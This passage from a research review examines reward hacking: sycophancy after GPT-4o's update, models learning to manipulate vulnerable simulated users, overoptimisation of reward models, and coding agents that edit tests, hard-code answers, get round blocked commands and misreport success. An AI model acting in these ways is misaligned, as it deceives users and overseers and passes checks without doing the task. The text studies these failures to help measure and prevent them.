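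This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI thought made sycophancy worse in some cases. Later tests of 14 models by Bhattacharjee and colleagues make this plausible. Placing a short profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

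OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to trust their response over the testers' doubts.

The trial with users could not have shown whether the model had improved, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that learns to win approval without helping people will look like an improvement in a test of approval. To detect this, OpenAI needed a separate measure, such as how often the model agreed with false claims.

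OpenAI could have foreseen that thumbs-up data might encourage agreement. Sharma and colleagues had published their analysis 18 months earlier, and OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' later results would have made the forecast more specific. Chatbot Arena is the most similar of their three datasets to thumbs-up data, because people rate answers to their own questions. It also showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims.

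The severity was harder to predict because each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, but he was commenting on OpenAI's explanation, not making a forecast.

### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The models used these words in metaphors, and the habit became more noticeable in GPT-5.4.

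The main clue came from the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, making these mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

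Training applied this reward only to Nerdy responses, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in other responses. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop helped to spread them. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and developers reused model-written answers as examples for further training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. Its training examples also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons suspiciously often.

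This case differs from the others because OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was based on human ratings, though the reward was still a proxy for something people were supposed to enjoy. The instructions for the personality were to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. A careful reader might have expected whimsical metaphors from them, but would have had no reason to expect goblins rather than other creatures or characters, such as dragons or wizards.

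People often like others to agree with them, so there was good reason to expect that training chatbots on approval would make them agree with users. The preference for goblins was an accident of one reward signal, and nobody could have predicted it from the signal's purpose. But OpenAI could have discovered it early by scoring a large sample of answers and checking which words were more common in the high-scoring ones, which is essentially what it did after the habit had spread. This check would not have shown whether the habit would carry over to other settings.

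### Susceptible users and changed preferences

Average approval can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

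Manipulating only susceptible users can raise average approval even when manipulating everyone would lower it. Suppose honest answers win approval from 70% of users, while manipulative answers win it from 95% of susceptible users but only 20% of others. If 2% of users are susceptible, manipulating everyone reduces average approval from 70% to 21.5%, while manipulating only the susceptible users raises it to 70.5%. A developer could therefore predict that a policy able to tell users apart might manipulate a few of them, but would struggle to notice a change of half a percentage point in a trial like OpenAI's.

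People can approve of something that doesn't benefit them because they want the right thing and wrongly believe they have received it, or because the system has changed what they want. The evaluators of the claw and those in Wen and colleagues' study were mistaken in the first way. They wanted a real grasp or a correct answer, and would presumably have withdrawn their approval if they had known the truth. A user who has come to want flattery would not withdraw it. Such a user is much like someone with adaptive preferences, which are a problem for desire theories of well-being.

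None of these training experiments measured whether real people's preferences changed. Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o describe what users approved of, not what they wanted before and after using it. Studies of people who talk to sycophantic models come closer to measuring this change. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the models that gave them again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which reports that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and promotes dependence on it.

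If people become more dependent on a chatbot that agrees with them, their later ratings may favour agreement even more. Training on those ratings would then reward the chatbot for satisfying a preference it had helped create. To test for this, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare their ratings with those of people who used a less agreeable model.

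## Learned reward models under increasing optimisation

Reward models overvalue some features of an answer, such as length and agreement with the user, and developers often discover which ones only after training. Even without knowing these features, a developer may want to know how far they can optimise a policy against the reward model before its answers get worse, and how much worse the answers would get with further optimisation.

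Measuring the effect of increasing optimisation against a learned reward model requires a true score for the policy at every stage of training, which takes a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a second reward model in place of human judges.

### A reward model in place of people

The researchers started with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier OpenAI project on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. As a language model earned more reward from a proxy, they could check its gold score without collecting new human labels.

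*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tests two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The paper compares stages of optimisation by their distance from the original policy, *d*, which is the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original.

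For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a *d* of about 1.2, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives about 2.4.

### Two fitted laws

With the original policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score at distance *d* closely followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-n selection, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

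The coefficient α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly the benefit erodes. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy.

As an illustration, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 for best-of-n. At *d* = 2 the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. The gain peaks at 2.5 when *d* = α/(2β) = 5, then falls to zero at *d* = 10. Halving β to 0.05 would double both the distance to the peak and the gain there. Reaching *d* = 5 by selection alone would take about 200 billion answers to each question. The largest test by Gao and colleagues used 60,000, which gives a *d* of about 3.2.

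The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently than the best-of-n curve. It peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its own peak distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = 4.5 with a gain of 1.8 and returns to zero at *d* = 12.2.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results when they then ran the experiment with 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. A developer who watches only that score during training sees it keep rising but has no reliable law to compare it with.

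### What moves the turning point

Larger proxies were safer to optimise. β fell smoothly as the proxy's parameter count grew, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference.

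Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, though the larger policy started from a higher score and gained less from optimisation.

Developers commonly lower the reward as the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy grows, hoping to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In these experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

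KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be assumed safe for the other.

### Tests on newer models

The original study used proxies from the GPT-3 generation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions.

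Their theory gives a ceiling on the improvement in gold score:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*)).

Here σ is the spread of gold scores among answers, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so the data cannot help anyone find a better answer than the best of those. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 2*M* answers is at most about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above the average.

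Adding data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. Even if every answer were relevant to every question, 600 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 would allow at most 5.2. The formula also suggests limiting optimisation to a *K* of roughly log(*pM*), since a larger *K* adds risk without raising the ceiling.

In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √log *M*. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth proportional to *M*. Growth in line with log *M* fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so it is less certain exactly how the peak grows than that it grows slowly. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. These fits concern the height of the peak, but the advice about where to stop comes from the theory, and *p* would be hard to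 measure. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

The reinforcement-learning law also describes some direct alignment methods, which train a language model directly on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as a judge and found that the law fit the relationship between *d* and how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

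Accuracy can start to fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning, whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% after 15 of 476 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the proxy reward rose. At step 45 the logged KL divergence was only 0.007, for a *d* below 0.1. If the logged KL is an average per token, as is common in such training, the divergence for a whole answer would be much larger, so the logged value may not be comparable with the distances in the other studies. Either way, a developer relying on a "safe" KL limit from an earlier paper would have had no warning of the fall in accuracy.

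### The angle between proxy and truth

The fitted laws describe a decline but do not explain it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives one explanation, a geometric account based on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. An upper limit on that angle is enough to derive a rule for when to stop optimising.

Suppose that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and that training is currently moving the policy at an angle φ to the proxy because it has reached the edge of the region of possible policies. The true reward may then be as much as φ + θ away from the direction of movement. Once this exceeds 90°, moving further could lower the true reward. Since the proxy rises at cos φ times its steepest possible rate, the condition is equivalent to

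cos φ < sin θ.

The developer should therefore stop training when the proxy's rate of increase per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum. If the two rewards could be up to 30° apart, training should stop when the rate falls below half its maximum. If they are at most 10° apart, training can continue until the rate falls to 17% of its maximum.

The researchers tested the rule in small artificial environments, mostly grids and randomly generated worlds, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With it, this never happened, but the average loss ranged from 10% to 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the environment. These losses occur because the rule stops training as soon as *any* true reward within the angle would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

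A developer also has to know θ. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the rule may offer no protection. The distance in the rule is the change in how often the policy takes each action in each state, which is hard to estimate in a large environment.

### Rare answers with enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true value plus the reward model's error and ask whether limiting KL divergence protects the true value. The answer depends on how rare very large errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises.

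Suppose the reward model's error is independent of an answer's true value, and under the original policy the probability of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³. A new policy could give answers with errors above *t* slightly more often and otherwise behave as before.

| Size of error sought | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | More than 10 | 0.15 |
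| Over 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | More than 100 | 0.003 |
| Over 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in a million | More than 1,000 | 0.00005 |

The average proxy reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The true value does not rise, because answers with huge errors are no better on average than other answers. In the last row, 999,999 answers in a million are the same as before, and the whole increase in average proxy reward comes from one hugely overrated answer.

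With a light-tailed error, this trick requires an impractically large KL divergence. If the error followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, giving answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 5,000, compared with 0.15 in the table. Optimisation therefore has to raise the true value as well. If the true value and the error are independent, normal and equally variable, half of any increase in the proxy comes from an increase in the true value.

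The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. They cannot exist if the reward is bounded. A test suite or a judge that returns only pass or fail cannot make an error of 1,000, so exploits of those graders need a different explanation.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, although one result for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that would earn extreme scores. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have gained about 0.02 in reward at a KL divergence of 13. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so a stronger search might find some with more extreme scores.

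Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, which is puzzling if reward models have light-tailed errors, because such errors should not cause a decline when they are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent, and that answers the proxy overrated tended to be bad. They also show that little dependence is needed. In their example, a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes random mistakes about mediocre ones, and its average error is zero at every level of quality. True values have a standard deviation of 1 and the mistakes a standard deviation of 2. Among answers scoring above 5, mediocre ones outnumber excellent ones by more than 10,000 to 1, so selecting harder brings the quality of the chosen answers back down to mediocre.

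### Correlation under familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward only under a reference policy. Under this definition, whether an optimiser exploits the proxy depends mainly on how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's.

Let *r* be the correlation, and measure each reward's improvement in standard deviations under the reference policy. The paper proves that

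true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of distance between policies. Here it compares how often they visit each state-action pair. With a correlation of 0.8, the square-root term in the bound is 0.6√χ². If the proxy has improved by 2 and χ² is 9, the true reward must have improved by at least (2 − 1.8) / 0.8 = 0.25. If further training increases the proxy improvement only to 2.2 but raises χ² to 16, the bound drops to −0.25, and the policy may be worse than the one it replaced.

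Chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more than KL divergence does. In the first row of the table of heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence was 0.15, but χ² would be about 100,000. A limit on χ² would therefore block that policy, which a limit on KL divergence would allow.

The researchers tested both penalties on a chatbot and in three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues used. A larger reward model supplied the chatbot's true reward. Higher numbers are better, and the units differ between rows.

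| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best χ² penalty | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tried |

Optimising the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the reference policy every time, while adding the penalty produced a better one. In the COVID simulator, the penalised policy achieved little of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, because staying close to the reference policy also rules out better policies that behave very differently. The results somewhat overstate how well the penalty works, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward.

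Liu and colleagues calculate exactly the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, instead of bounding it. In the example above, this changes the guarantees only from 0.25 and −0.25 to about 0.26 and −0.24. Their method still needs a value for *r*, and they searched for the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

One version of their method comes closer to predicting a particular exploit. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration, and finds the weights that would make a given policy look worst. The policy is vulnerable on the features with large weights. This version can only identify features that somebody has listed, so an analysis of the COVID proxy's own features could not have identified the missing political cost. The policies trained with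 this version also lost some of their advantage when the researchers judged them on features missing from training.

### One curve for many exploits

A developer who has coefficients fitted to a similar proxy and the same training method can use them to estimate when the true score will stop rising, but not to identify the behaviour that will cause the decline. Wang and colleagues describe verbosity, agreement and invented reasoning as complementary strategies that together drive proxy and true reward apart. The scaling laws measure only how fast the two separate.

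*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* supports this. It added a correction for length, one of these strategies, to the training objective. The correction changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse. A forecaster who had correctly named length as an exploit would still have been wrong to expect that correcting for it would stop the decline.

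The smooth curves are also averages over many questions, so α and β don't predict which answer a proxy will select for a particular question. Gao and colleagues print the answers that one small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.55.

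The gold model's preference for the pothole over the sponge also shows that the gold model was itself a proxy. *Correlated Proxies* did not train its chatbot on the "true" reward because it found that enough optimisation could hack that reward as well. The measured declines therefore leave out any fault the gold model shares with the proxy, and any difference between the gold model and what people want.

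Gao and colleagues expected their laws to hold only for policies too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that more capable policies might break the trend. A policy that suddenly finds a discrete exploit, such as a string that a judge always accepts, could also break it.

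## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A unit test only passes or fails, so unlike a reward model it cannot give a program an enormous score by mistake. But it checks only what somebody thought to check. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) recounts an early example involving GenProg, a system that produced programs by a process resembling evolution. GenProg was supposed to sort a list, but the checker tested only whether the output was in order. GenProg therefore returned an empty list, which anyone who had read the checker could have predicted.

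Today's coding agents are language models that read and edit files and run programs with little supervision. NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes that developers began to encounter reward hacking in language models as they turned to reinforcement learning for tasks such as software development. Tests also matter after training. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench* that agents produce more code than any developer can review, so a passed test suite becomes the main evidence that the code works.

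There are three main ways for an agent to pass the tests without doing the task. It can special-case the tests by recognising their inputs and returning the expected answers, as the lookup table did in the sorting example. It can alter the checker, for instance by editing the tests. Or it can retrieve an answer that somebody else has already written. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a benchmark of software problems. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known fix.

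### Asking a model not to cheat

METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that frontier models were hacking its tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions one of the more elaborate cases, in which a model interfered with the clock that timed its program. METR also tried changing the instructions, and Rogero reproduces the results.

| What METR added to the instructions | How often the model hacked the reward |
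|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to stick to the kind of solution the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A polite request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| An explanation that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 5, so METR may have run as few as 20 attempts per prompt. If so, 80% and 70% differ by only two attempts. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the rate stayed high than that any particular wording changed it.

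A larger and more recent test gave a similar result. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents. Prompts that stressed valid methods reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid, so ignorance does not explain the cheating.

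### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Zhong and colleagues found a case where instructions made much more difference. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained contest problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real faults in larger software projects, and changed the tests to contradict each task's written description. In one version they altered a single expected answer, so that a test might require 5 where the description implied 4. In the other they kept the original test and added a second one that contradicted it.

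Agents had instructions to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass was a cheat. When one expected answer in the tests was altered, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the contest problems. When the tests contradicted each other, it cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. But Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the cheats corrected a test that really was wrong. A developer might have welcomed those corrections, even though they broke the instructions.

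The strictest prompt forbade cheating and told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On contest problems with contradictory tests, it cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and that of OpenAI's o3 from over 85% to 33%. Strict wording had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, cutting GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. But when agents could end a run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

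These results suggest that giving a model an acceptable alternative to cheating helps, whereas METR's prompts only told models what not to do. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differed. Part of the fall in cheating also occurred because flagging a task ended the run, so an agent that flagged early had no later chance to cheat.

### Tasks with an honest solution

*EvilGenie* mostly uses problems that agents can solve honestly. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard contest problems and most of the tests, which the agents could read and edit. The researchers hid up to ten tests per problem. Language models and other automatic checks then flagged suspicious solutions for people to review.

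On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each hacked 0.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1%. The other nine problems had tests that contained errors or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models hard-code a valid alternative answer more readily than a wrong one, though nine problems are too few to be sure. If so, this might explain why GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely cheated on similar problems in *ImpossibleBench*.

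The rates also depend on what counts as cheating. Claude Code wrote a "heuristic" solution to 20.7% of the sound problems, such as one that worked on small inputs and guessed the same answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Including it would raise Claude Code's rate from 2.1% to about 23%. Some of these incomplete solutions also passed the hidden tests, so those tests cannot determine which solutions should count as cheating.

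*SpecBench*, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a much broader measure of reward hacking, which is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. The agent sees tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features as a real user would. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden one might join them, group the results and filter the groups. The 30 tasks range from a small program for reading data files to a complete operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

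The worst gaps grew with task size, with the 90th percentile rising by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, however. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is plainly an exploit. Other agents wrote features that worked separately but not together, which an honest but careless programmer could also do.

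*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used longer tasks that could be solved honestly, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, and recorded every command the agents ran. The rate at which agents took a forbidden shortcut ranged from 0% to 13.9% across the 13 models. Where a model's reasoning was visible, it included an explicit rationale for 72% of the exploits, usually that the shortcut was efficient or practical.

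The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on written examples, exploited 0.6% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because all of the models' later training differed. At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, models with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher exploitation rates than the same company's other models.

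### Whether more capable models cheat more

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more seems contradictory. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, except that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero reports that Cursor also found more hacking among more capable models, except in the GPT family. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with smaller gaps for stronger models. Gabor and colleagues saw no clear trend over time, apart from a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

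The *SpecBench* result conflicts with the others less than it appears to. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between its visible and hidden scores was close to the share of hidden tests it failed. A weaker programmer will fail more hidden tests whether or not it is gaming the visible ones. The result shows that stronger models write code that fits together better, but they could still be more willing to cheat when they cannot succeed honestly.

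A model's overall cheating rate also depends on how often it gets stuck. Suppose a weak model gets stuck on 60% of ordinary tasks and cheats on 10% of those, for an overall rate of 6%. A strong model gets stuck on only 10% but cheats on 40% of those, for an overall rate of 4%, so it looks more honest. On impossible tasks, both models always get stuck. If they cheat at the same rates when stuck as before, the ranking reverses, with the weak model cheating on 10% of tasks and the strong one on 40%.

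This calculation assumes that agents cheat only when stuck, but they sometimes cheat on tasks they can solve. In one of Thaman's runs, o3 found precomputed answers among the task's files and copied them in two steps, while an honest solution takes about eight. After Thaman removed those files, o3 solved the task itself.

Developers' training choices probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. The table ranks five of Thaman's models by how often they produced correct results.

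| Model | Correct results | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were the most successful of the 13 models and almost equally capable on these tasks. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 exploited none of the standard versions, while o3 exploited more than a tenth of them. A forecaster could not have predicted this difference from capability alone.

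### Hard tasks and blocked routes

Task difficulty predicts exploitation more reliably. Thaman's harder versions of the tasks had more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but offered the same shortcuts. The typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. For the models with the lowest exploit rates, the increase was too small to be convincing alone, but the pattern across models was clear. An agent's record on easy tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour on difficult ones.

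Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Exploits increased sharply in chains of five, where agents first met a step graded against hidden data. Until then, they could check their own work. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent cannot tell whether its honest attempt has succeeded. Repeated failure may have a similar effect. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

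The exploit an agent chooses depends partly on who trained it. On the same set of impossible tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods of cheating, each in more than 14% of cases. Thaman saw a difference even between the two DeepSeek models. V3 mainly found leaked answers, while R1-Zero mainly skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation.

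These habits help predict the effect of a countermeasure. Making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but did not stop models from special-casing. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but worsened performance on the original, solvable tasks.

When an agent's preferred route is blocked, it can also look for another. Rogero describes how Qwen's developers blocked certain commands that gave agents access to a code-sharing site, and the agents tried to reach it with different commands. In 2026, some agents went outside the test environment.

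Thaman got more encouraging results by restricting access to files, protecting the grader and verifying each step. Together, these measures reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and hardly changed the success rate. The combination worked much better than any single measure, as one would expect if agents try another exploit when one is blocked. Thaman warns that more capable models may find subtler exploits, so the same defences could become less effective.

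### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test or report that the test was wrong.

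When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record often had a large effect, raising gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%.

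Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who were not given it.

These results may arise because an accepted cheat acts as permission, or because it shows agents a method that works. Vaid tested the permission explanation by changing only the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. But it cannot be the whole explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats still showed how to get past the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

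Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% did so, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation. The models were not trained during these experiments.

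Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheat does not always spread. Agents were more likely to cheat after seeing honest teammates fail. When they saw six failing teammates and no cheats to copy, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

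Warnings from honest agents worked best before anyone had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Testing one agent alone would therefore have badly underestimated cheating in these teams. Which models are most susceptible is less clear. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so it remains unclear how often cheating would start and spread this way in ordinary use.

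### Lower rates in the newest models

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably report what they had done. Agents also cheat outside tests. The research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

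The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to cheat much less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. This definition covers more than passing tests dishonestly, so the rates are not directly comparable with those from the coding benchmarks.

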